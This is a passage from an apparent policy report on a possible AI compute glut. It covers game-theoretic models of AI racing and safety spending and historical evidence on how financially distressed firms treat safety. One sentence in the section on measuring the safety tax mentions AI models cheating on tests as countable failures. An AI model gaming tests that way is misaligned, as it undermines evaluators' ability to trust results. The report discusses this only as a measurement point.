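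The checks would probably be weakest when they were most needed, because a neocloud desperate for customers has little reason to ask them difficult questions. A customer could also divide its work between several providers so that none saw all of it, although this is inconvenient for a large training run. Anyone who bought the chips outright would have no provider to check them, so a government would need to track sales as well.

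### Public purchase

Ramzanali suggests that the government buy some of the stranded data centers and turn them into a public cloud. The national laboratories already run large computers, and Congress could authorize them to buy more. The laboratories could then offer the chips to researchers through the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that so far exists only as a pilot.

If B300s rent for $1 an hour and the building sells for half its original price, a 100-megawatt data center with 48,000 used chips might cost about $1.5 billion, compared with about $3.8 billion for a new one. The task force that designed the research program in 2023 asked for $2.6 billion over six years, so buying even the used data center would take more than half of that.

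Ramzanali himself warns that public bidders could artificially raise the price of stranded data centers. That would be hard to avoid, since any additional serious bidder tends to raise the price, and the extra money would go to the lenders who financed the overbuild. The laboratories would also need money and authority before the crash, because a court can approve a sale within three months and Congress often takes longer than that to pass a budget.

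The government could also rent the same 48,000 chips. Three years' use at $1 per chip-hour would cost about $1.3 billion, and the government would not have to hire people to run them. Buying would leave the public with a powered building at the end and would protect researchers from higher rents if a shortage returned while the chips were still useful.

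## Whether cheap compute speeds up the race and lowers safety

Whoever ends up with surplus chips can use them to make AI systems safer or to get ahead of rivals. Cheap compute makes both easier, so it could help or harm safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) identified the conditions for each outcome, using a model in which developers compete for a prize and share the risk of a disaster.

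### How the model works

Each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit. It uses an amount *X*<sub>p</sub> to improve performance and an amount *X*<sub>s</sub> to improve safety:

*p* = *B* × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>*β*</sup>

*s* = *A* × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup> × *p*<sup>−*θ*</sup>

Performance, *p*, is how capable the developer's system is. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% chance of avoiding one. *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at performance work and safety work, respectively. The exponents *β* and *α* measure how strongly performance and safety respond to compute. If *β* is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance.

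The exponent *θ* (theta) measures the safety tax, meaning how much harder a more capable system is to keep safe. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, unless the developer spends more on safety. If *θ* is 0, performance doesn't affect those odds. *θ* could be negative if customers bought only systems that were both capable and safe, which Jensen and his coauthors think might happen with self-driving cars.

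A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the total performance of all developers, so two equal rivals each have a chance of one half. A disaster caused by any of them ruins the prize for everyone. The chance that nobody causes one, *σ* (sigma), is the product of every developer's *s*/(1 + *s*). Each developer's expected payoff is then

*u* = *σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*X*<sub>s</sub> + *X*<sub>p</sub>)

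The first term is the chance of winning a prize worth 1 with no disaster. The second is the chance of a disaster multiplied by *d*, the developer's own loss from it, and the third is the cost of compute. The payoff excludes losses to the rest of the world. Each developer chooses the two amounts of compute that give it the highest payoff, given what its rivals choose.

### When cheaper compute lowers safety

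Suppose the price of compute falls by 75%, so that the same money buys four times as much for both purposes. Putting the first equation into the second gives

*s* = (*A*/*B*<sup>*θ*</sup>) × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup> × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>−*θβ*</sup>

Multiplying both amounts of compute by *c* therefore multiplies *s* by *c*<sup>*α* − *θβ*</sup>. More compute lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold is *θ* = 1. Quadrupling compute then multiplies *s* by 0.71 if *θ* is 1.5 (4<sup>−0.25</sup>) and by 1.41 if *θ* is 0.5 (4<sup>0.25</sup>).

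Developers might also change how they divide their compute. For two identical developers, the choices that maximize each one's payoff satisfy

*rX*<sub>s</sub> = *ασk* and *rX*<sub>p</sub> = *βσ*(¼ − *θk*), where *k* = (½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)

The left sides are the dollars a developer spends on safety and on performance. The price does not appear on the right, so a lower price changes these budgets only if it changes safety. If the extra compute has made a disaster more likely, *k* rises and the developer moves money from performance to safety. This restores only part of the lost safety, because a full recovery would remove the reason for moving the money. Between identical rivals, cheaper compute therefore lowers safety if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

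The table shows the results for two developers that each start with a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster and would lose as much from a disaster as they would gain from winning. Both *α* and *β* are 0.5, and the price of compute falls by 75%.

| | *θ* = 1.5 | *θ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster before the price falls | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Chance afterwards, if budgets stay the same | 13.4% | 7.0% |
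| Chance afterwards, once developers adjust | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Share of compute that goes to safety, before and after | 35%, then 42% | 26%, then 21% |

The share of compute that a developer gives to safety is a poor guide to how safe the developer is. In this example, the share rises and falls with the danger.

### How to measure the safety tax

Nobody has measured *θ*, and capability has no natural unit. But the dividing line depends only on whether *θβ* exceeds *α*, and both can be measured without such a unit. To measure *θβ*, researchers could train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, use the same amount of safety compute on each, and record how quickly the odds of good behavior worsen. They could measure *α* by varying the safety compute for a single model. However, researchers can count only small failures, such as cheating on a test, and these may not follow the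 same pattern as disasters.

Jensen and his coauthors cite one piece of evidence that *θ* may be low. Experiments in 2022 found that as language models got larger, those trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improved at similar rates. The evidence is weak because the experiments varied model size rather than the compute used on the models, and tested chatbots far less capable than today's.

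Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes more pessimistic assumptions. In his model, four times the compute doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, because half of what safety researchers learn does not depend on compute. Very roughly, that corresponds to a *β* of 0.5 and an *α* of 0.3, so cheap compute would lower safety whenever *θ* was above about 0.6. Gan chose his numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

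Even if cheap compute made safety research more productive, developers might use some of the benefit to develop AI faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

### A price advantage for one developer

Jensen and his coauthors also model a case in which one developer pays less for compute than its rival. If the advantage is large enough, the chance of a disaster falls toward zero, because the rival can hardly compete. The favored developer can then stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety.

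Unless *θ* is low, the first cuts in the price one developer pays for compute reduce safety, because that developer uses much of the extra compute to compete. Even favoring the more cautious developer can backfire, since a less cautious rival may neglect safety to keep up.

If a crash led to consolidation, the model suggests that a single dominant developer would be safer than several close rivals. The same does not necessarily hold for a merger that turns a distant second into a serious challenger. When *θ* is high, helping the leader is generally better in the model than helping the follower.

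The result depends on the prize being fixed. Jensen and coauthors acknowledge that it would not strictly hold if developers also valued advanced AI for its own sake. A dominant company could still earn more by selling a better model, so it would have a reason to keep improving performance even without a rival.

An overbuild would not give any developer a price advantage if everyone could rent chips at the same low price. Even a company that owns idle chips bears a cost when it uses them, because it gives up the rent that somebody else would pay. In a crash, the main advantage would be having money when rivals had none, which the model does not include.

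### What the model leaves out

Jensen and his coauthors found their results numerically, using a program that recalculates each developer's best response to the others until nobody wants to change. They checked each claim at many combinations of parameter values, so the claims are strong regularities, not proofs. However, the algebra above confirms the first claim for two identical developers when *α* is 0.5 or less.

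A more important limitation for studying an overbuild is that the model keeps the set of developers fixed and assumes they can always pay for compute, although the cost reduces their payoffs. In a crash, some developers might fail, others might enter, and all of them might have to reconsider how fast to develop AI. The model also has no dates, so it cannot show whether cheap compute would make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

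### What happens when more developers join

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of rival teams affects risk. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus care wins, and causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its level of care.

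In the model, the risk of disaster also depends on enmity, *e*, which is how much teams mind losing to one another. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a level of care of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of a disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

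More teams also mean more risk if every team knows how capable all of them are. If each team knows only its own capability, more teams lower the risk only when differences in capability matter a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the chance of a disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. At a *μ* of 3, it rises from 8% to 17%.

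A surplus of chips could therefore do harm by letting more teams compete and by making differences in computing power matter less, which amounts to lowering *μ*.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe happens if the loosest restrictions pass an unknown limit. If the prize is small enough, competition is most dangerous between two players, because with more players, loosening restrictions a little is less likely to decide who wins. By Polborn's formula, three players are more cautious than two only if winning is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. Developers who expect enormous rewards from AI may not meet that condition.

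A later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, comes closer to the case of cheap compute. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety toward speed. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. With few firms, the extra resources can also make that AI safer. Above a critical number of firms, they make it more dangerous, and firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

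If this model is right, the surplus's effect on safety depends heavily on who uses it. Cheap chips could improve safety if a crash had left only a few developers, but they would reduce it if they brought in enough new developers to pass the critical number.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three developers, the period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Both figures are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute values.

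| Change from three developers | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| One leaves | 28 months | 53% |
| One or two join | 15 months | 81% |
| The prize for winning shrinks by two-thirds | 29 months | 49% |

Newcomers have a smaller effect than a departure partly because developers can hardly go any faster. With four developers, each already puts 95% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, leaving none for customers. Gan also assumes that a newcomer is as good as the existing developers and has as much compute. A company that had just rented surplus chips would start far behind, so the third row probably exaggerates the effect of entry.

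### Whether newcomers could catch up

Cheaper compute helps leaders as well as followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines improvements in chips and algorithms, which cut the cost of training one image-recognition system from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The paper distinguishes an access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each person gets more performance for the same money. Leaders usually stay ahead because they benefit from the performance effect too.

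The same reasoning applies to a fall in rents, except that the leader may have signed take-or-pay contracts at the old prices. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on compute and a follower spends $100 million. If rents fall by 80% and both pay the new price, each can buy five times as much, and the leader still has ten times as much as the follower. If the leader must keep paying the old prices, its $1 billion buys no more than before, and the follower has half as much compute as the leader instead of a tenth. A glut could therefore narrow the gap more than an ordinary improvement in technology does, at least until those contracts end.

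Followers can also catch up when extra performance stops being useful. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) believe that existing models are already good enough for almost all normal business uses. They note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model at the time, had leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. But where customers mainly want to beat a competitor, as in trading or lawsuits, even a slightly better model can be worth much more.

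Others doubt that many newcomers would arrive or succeed. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis from July, finds that entrants never close the gap, even though it puts the chance of a crash at 25%. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments first. But if chips were cheap for only two or three years, firms that waited would risk missing the low prices.

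Developers that never reach the frontier could still spread dangerous capabilities. Pilz and his coauthors report that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years and that, for image recognition, the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months. Together, those rates cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, an 80% fall in compute rents would put a given capability within reach of smaller developers about 15 months sooner, leaving governments and leading developers that much less time to prepare defenses.

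### Scarce chips, cheap chips and less money

People who study the race disagree about what would ease it. MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarce compute to help. They think voters' opposition to data centers will slow construction, making new models more expensive to train and developers less likely to lose customers to a rival's next model. Developers could then escape what the two call a "prisoner's dilemma", spend less on training and use their chips to serve customers.

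The model by Jensen and his coauthors supports only part of this argument. In the model, more expensive compute leads to less capable systems, but the price does not directly affect how much a developer spends on performance. Each developer would spend about as much as before to stay level with its rival and get less performance for the money. Scarcity would slow progress, and would make it safer if *θ* was above the dividing line, but it would not make the rivalry less intense.

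A second view is that cheap compute would intensify the race by letting more rivals enter. A third is that a crash would weaken the race whatever happened to chip prices, because investors would no longer expect the winner to make a fortune. In Gan's model, a smaller prize slows developers more than losing a competitor does.

But a crash could also make developers less patient. In Gan's model, a developer keeps delaying as long as another month reduces the danger by more than a threshold, which is 8.3% a month in the main case. Shrinking the prize by two-thirds lowers the threshold to 4.5%. If investors also began to demand a return of 12% a year instead of the 3% that Gan assumes, the threshold would rise to 6.75%, undoing 60% of the reduction.

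*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that impatience favors racing. In its model, two firms choose how fast to go while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Racing is the only stable outcome if the risk is low, and restraint is the only one if it is high. At risk levels in between, either can last. Restraint is harder to keep up when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can build a lead before the other responds. Plentiful idle chips would probably make this worse, since a firm could build a bigger lead in that time.

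Their model takes the rate of safety progress as given, so it cannot show whether cheap compute would also speed up safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two countries, also takes that rate as given.

### What happened in 2026

Compute was scarce for most of 2026, and the leading developers did not behave as MacCarthy and Klaus would predict. Anthropic kept buying short-term compute even though the cost helped push it into an operating loss, and METR's estimates suggest that Anthropic's progress sped up. The shortage also did not push most compute toward customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This is only one company, and the share might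 have been even higher without the shortage.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. He cited danger, not the price of chips. Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

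The shortage seems to have hurt smaller companies more. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that firms that rent and resell computing capacity were finding it harder to get enough, and that some had begun to buy their own chips. This fits the idea that scarcity keeps newcomers out, although these firms run models for customers and do not compete to build the most capable ones.

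New developers did not rush in when rents began to fall in November. According to brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, some AI startups had rented too much compute and were quietly trying to sublet the excess. But rents were still far above what owners needed to break even, so nobody yet knows how many developers would enter if compute became cheap.

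Investors also kept funding the race after November's market crash. MacCarthy and Klaus put the losses in the crash at about $3 trillion and report that Anthropic cut the valuation it was seeking from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. But the company later completed its record share offering, and by December 4 its shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

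## What financially distressed firms do with safety in other industries

Most models of the AI race assume that developers can pay for whatever safety work they choose. After a market crash, some would be unable to. Airlines, mines, railroads and oil drillers have run short of money many times, and economists have studied how their accident records changed. Financial trouble usually made firms less safe, but the effect was often small, and in some groups of firms researchers found no effect.

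### Why a firm short of money might cut safety

Safety spending is easy to postpone because the effects of cutting it can take years to appear. An airline needs fuel to fly each day, but it may train its mechanics less for years without noticing a problem. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that serious accidents are also rare, so managers struggle to show investors what a precaution is worth. A firm that can't borrow may turn down precautions that would save more money than they cost.

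Managers also give less weight to savings the firm may not survive to collect. Suppose a $10 million repair would save the firm $15 million three years from now. At 10% interest, that saving is worth $11.3 million today, so a healthy firm makes the repair. If the firm has a 30% chance of failing first, the saving is worth only $7.9 million to its owners, so the firm skips the repair.

Finally, the owners of a company can lose only what they have put into it. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes how this can lead a firm to take risks, because bankruptcy would free it from paying for most of the damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

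A hypothetical firm worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $500 million a year. The owners can lose at most $1 billion, so their expected loss is only $10 million a year, and the other $490 million falls on victims or taxpayers. A precaution that removed the risk for $100 million a year would save society five times its cost, but it would save the owners only a tenth of what they spent, so they would not pay for it unless somebody made them.

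Debt makes the problem worse. If the same firm owes $900 million, its shareholders have only $100 million to lose, and their expected loss from the accident falls to $1 million a year. In general, their expected loss is *p* × min(*V* − *D*, *L*), where *p* is the chance of an accident, *L* the damage, *V* the value of the firm and *D* its debt. As the firm approaches insolvency, *V* − *D* approaches zero, and so does the shareholders' financial reason to prevent the accident. The lenders' expected loss is now $9 million a year, but they and the shareholders together still bear only 2% of the damage.

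### Forces in the other direction

A struggling firm is also the least able to survive an accident, which may stop its revenue. Regulators can ground an airline or shut a reactor, and customers may leave. *Consumer Choice and Corporate Bankruptcy* (2023) reports experiments in which merely learning that a firm had filed for bankruptcy made people willing to pay 18% to 35% less for its products, partly because they expected quality to fall. A bankrupt firm therefore has good reason to show that its quality has not fallen, though it has less revenue to spend on doing so.

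Regulators can watch weak firms more closely, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with airlines in financial trouble. A shrinking firm also runs fewer flights or shifts, so there are fewer opportunities for accidents. And some economists argue that debt forces managers to run a firm with more discipline, which could make it safer.

The evidence so far suggests that pressure from lenders makes workplaces less safe. When a company breaks the terms of its loans, its lenders gain power over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety got worse at such companies and attributes this to lenders' pressure to cut costs. Lenders might insist on precautions where an accident could destroy the assets that secure their loans, but an injured worker rarely threatens repayment.

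### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before, so that the cost of an accident could not itself create a link between low margins and accidents. She also adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time.

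In Rose's sample, an airline's accident rate was 7.4% lower when its margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation. For an average airline of the 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The basic estimate is imprecise, and chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about 7% of the time. But the link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. Some airlines having managers who are better at both profit and safety would not explain that result.

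The effect seems to come from the smaller airlines. Rose estimates that a 7.6-point fall in margin raised their accident rate by roughly 17% to 23%, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to prove that the groups differ, so Rose also examined incidents, hazardous events that end without serious harm and are almost 30 times as common. Across 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, each extra point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. Among the largest airlines, the more profitable ones reported more incidents. Airlines have some choice about which incidents they report, so the accident figures are more trustworthy. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or that the FAA may have left them less freedom to cut back on safety.

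*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) studied Canadian airlines and also found more accidents where margins were lower. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's summary, it found some evidence that debt mattered too, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. The judgment-proof problem should be worst at those airlines, because their shareholders have nothing left to lose.

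Several earlier studies of airlines found little connection between finances and accidents, though Rose thinks their samples were too small to detect one. Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to his university, BYU, every 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, made an accident 7% less likely. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety when a small saving would get them to their target. But an airline can fall far short of last year's profit and still have plenty of cash, so the study doesn't quite test the effect of financial distress.

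In a 2013 paper on US airlines, Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios studied financial distress and bankruptcy separately. Airlines in distress lost more bags and arrived late more often, but service improved once they entered bankruptcy. A likely reason is that Chapter 11 relieves an airline of many old payments just when it needs to win back customers. The most dangerous period may therefore be the months before a firm files, when it is still trying to pay everyone. However, the pattern may not hold for safety, because passengers notice a lost bag the same day but can't see skipped maintenance.

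### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw used a much larger sample, matching official injury records from 25,380 American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical variation in the sample, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. That effect is larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection ending in a fine reduces injuries. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, so the injuries were probably not causing the debt.

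Companies with less cash also had more injuries, but that link vanished when the two economists compared each workplace only with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, a temporary tax cut let American companies bring home foreign profits cheaply. In 2007 and 2008, companies whose loans happened to come due during the financial crisis had trouble replacing them. When oil prices rose, companies that produced oil had more money for their other businesses.

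The results of all three comparisons were broadly in the same direction. A typical increase in cash flow lowered injuries by 8% to 12%, and the effect was strongest at companies with a lot of debt. Each comparison has weaknesses, and the oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But the three events were unrelated, so it is unlikely that all three comparisons are wrong in the same direction.

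A 2003 study by Filer and Golbe found instead that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it counted violations found by inspectors, not injuries. A company that cuts training and supervision can hurt more people without breaking a rule.

Booms can also make firms less safe. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and violations rose substantially, because the output lost by stopping work for safety was now worth more. When a mine's owner gained cash without any change in the value of the mine's own output, injuries fell. So a firm is safest when it has money and no reason to hurry. An AI crash would take away developers' money, but whether it would also remove their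 reason to hurry depends on how much they still wanted to beat their rivals.

### Bhopal

Averages can hide rare disasters. The worst industrial accident in history happened in Bhopal, at a pesticide factory with far too much capacity. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary had built the plant to make about 5,000 tonnes a year, but Indian farmers bought much less, and by 1984 the plant was running at perhaps a quarter of its capacity and losing money. The company looked for a buyer and, when none appeared, planned to dismantle parts of the plant and ship them abroad.

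On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticide. The reaction heated the tank, and a cloud of gas escaped over the Indian city of Bhopal while residents slept. Indian authorities have recognized more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates exceed 15,000.

Several protections were out of use that night. Managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the tank cold, a flare tower for burning escaping gas was out of service until a pipe could be replaced, and a scrubber for neutralizing the gas was on standby. The company had also roughly halved the unit's crew. Production of the chemical had stopped weeks earlier, but the tanks were still full.

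How the water got in is still disputed. Indian investigators and former workers blame a crew who were washing out pipes without first sealing them off from the tank. Union Carbide says a disgruntled employee attached a hose on purpose. The cause matters less for judging the effect of cost-cutting, because the protections were there to contain a reaction whatever started it. Engineers disagree about how much the protections would have helped, since the scrubber was not designed for such a large release. The plant was also designed to store the chemical in such large tanks well before it began losing money. Cost-cutting removed protections from a plant that was already dangerous, and nobody can say what would have happened that night if the plant had been profitable.

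Union Carbide settled with the Indian government over the Bhopal disaster for $470 million in 1989. The parent company survived and could have paid more, so the settlement limited its loss, not bankruptcy. A firm can escape most of the cost of a disaster through the courts as well as through bankruptcy.

### The railroad safety law of 1893

In the 1890s, American railroad workers joined most freight cars by stepping between them and guiding a metal link into place by hand. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, counted 433 men killed and more than 11,000 injured while coupling cars in the year to June 1893. In March 1893, Congress ordered the railroads to fit automatic couplers and air brakes by January 1, 1898. Two months later, a financial panic began that bankrupted many of the railroads.

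The railroads did not fit the equipment in time. In mid-1897, six months before the deadline, about half their cars had automatic couplers. The railroads said they lacked the money, and the Commission moved the deadline to January 1900 and then to August 1900. The law was not repealed during the slump, but it took effect 31 months late.

Coupling killed about 280 men in the last year before the final deadline and about 200 in the year after it. Injuries fell from roughly 5,200 to 2,800. If the original deadline would have brought the same improvement, the delay led to about 200 deaths. This is a rough guess because many railroads might have missed the original deadline even in good times.

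The slump had made railroad work safer. One employee in 320 died on the job in the year to June 1893, and one in 428 died the next year, when hardly any of the new equipment was required yet. Railroads ran fewer trains and had presumably laid off their least experienced men first. By 1902 the new couplers were in use, but business was booming and the death rate had risen to one in 401. A regulator who judged the railroads by their accidents in 1894 would have concluded that hard times were good for safety, even though the railroads were postponing work that would later save lives.

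### Nuclear plants after deregulation

The best-known evidence that commercial pressure need not harm safety comes from nuclear power. Around 2000, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed in the electricity market. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the sold reactors with the rest, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, even though the reactors produced considerably more electricity.

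In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman suggests that the owners were protecting their income. A reactor costs little to run once built, so its owner loses a large profit every day it is offline. The old utilities could often pass the cost of outages on to their customers.

The improvement may not have been real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and method, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. People had feared that safety would get worse, but even if Lei and Tsai are right, it did not noticeably do so.

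But these plants were very profitable rather than distressed, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner has no future profits to protect. The result also depended on a regulator that could shut down an unsafe reactor. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some evidence that regulatory scrutiny works. It finds that reactors whose operating licenses took longer to review later had fewer safety events, though reviewers did not choose those reactors at random.

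*New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, from edie, describes a study of American airlines and railroads and British nuclear power that likewise found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation. The study did find risks during the transition, when companies were quickly cutting staff and changing managers, as AI companies would in a crash.

### Making oil drillers prove they can pay

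When firms take risks because they will never have to pay for the damage, governments can require them to guarantee the money in advance. In Texas, oil and gas drillers must plug wells that have stopped producing, because unplugged wells can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Small drillers often went bankrupt first and left the job to the state, so in 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond or similar guarantee. The companies that issue bonds charge more to drillers with weak finances or a bad record, and may refuse them.

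*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) compared small and large drillers before and after the law. Small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after it, while large ones, which already had plenty to lose, hardly changed. Some of the small drillers with the worst records left the industry, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This is strong evidence that the judgment-proof problem is real, because a rule aimed at it changed the behavior of the firms that the theory predicts will have it.

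It was far from a complete solution. A driller with 100 or more wells needs a bond of only $250,000 in total. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), so plugging 100 would cost $2 million to $18 million. In May 2025, Texas still had nearly 8,900 inactive wells whose owners were bankrupt or had disappeared, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. When a bankrupt driller leaves pollution behind, "If the money is gone, the money is gone," says Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *Norfleet in Inside Climate News* (2026). The bonds had an effect despite being so small, which suggests that they worked mainly by keeping out the worst drillers and much less by paying for the damage.

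Firms can also get rid of a liability by selling it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Wells near the end of their lives tended to pass from larger firms to smaller ones. Five years after a sale, an idle well was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that had stayed with its owner. Some buyers could run old wells more cheaply, so not every sale was a way to escape the liability.

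Bonds have drawbacks as well. A small firm that cannot find an insurer may have to deposit the full sum in cash, which could cost it 10% a year or more, and some safe firms will give up. Bankruptcies also come in waves, so an insurer that has guaranteed a whole industry may face most of its claims at once. In one year of the pandemic, 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*.

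If the law made the firm worth $1 billion insure against $10 billion of damage, a 1% annual chance of an accident would cost the insurer $100 million a year on average, and the firm would pay at least that in premiums. A precaution that removed the risk for $80 million would then be worth buying, although it would have saved the uninsured owners only $10 million. This incentive works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. Governments have also tended to limit the cover they require where damage could be enormous. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the compulsory cover for an American nuclear plant at about $660 million, far below the cost of a severe accident.

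### How far this applies to AI developers

If distress raised AI accident rates by 10%, in line with the rise in injuries in these studies, a 1% annual chance of disaster would become 1.1%. For a disaster that would cause $50 billion in damage, that adds $50 million a year in expected damage. But the studies mostly measure ordinary ups and downs in a firm's finances, and a developer facing bankruptcy might cut safety much more deeply.

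Firms protected safety best where failures were quick and obvious. A reactor, for example, stops earning money the day it shuts down. AI developers also lose money during outages, so they would probably keep paying to prevent them in a market crash. But a developer that tests a new model less thoroughly may see no difference for months, or ever if the flaw appears only in unusual situations. Such testing resembles the maintenance that passengers can't see. Until flaws appear, a low accident count would be weak evidence of safety, as it was for the railroads in 1894.

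Inspection is weaker in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. American reactors have government inspectors permanently on site, and the regulator can order a plant to close. In AI, the White House accord of September 2026 sets no penalties. Rose's finding that the largest airlines stayed safe when profits fell may therefore not apply to AI developers. If those airlines stayed safe because the FAA forced them to, a large AI developer without such a regulator might behave more like a small airline.

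Whether a developer would bear the losses from an accident it caused depends on the size of the accident and the developer's market value. A developer worth $1 trillion would have to pay for nearly all of a $50 billion accident if the courts held it responsible. If a crash reduced its value to $20 billion, it could pay for at most 40%. An overbuild could therefore make some developers judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they owe. A crash would change little for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, because no developer could cover those damages even now.

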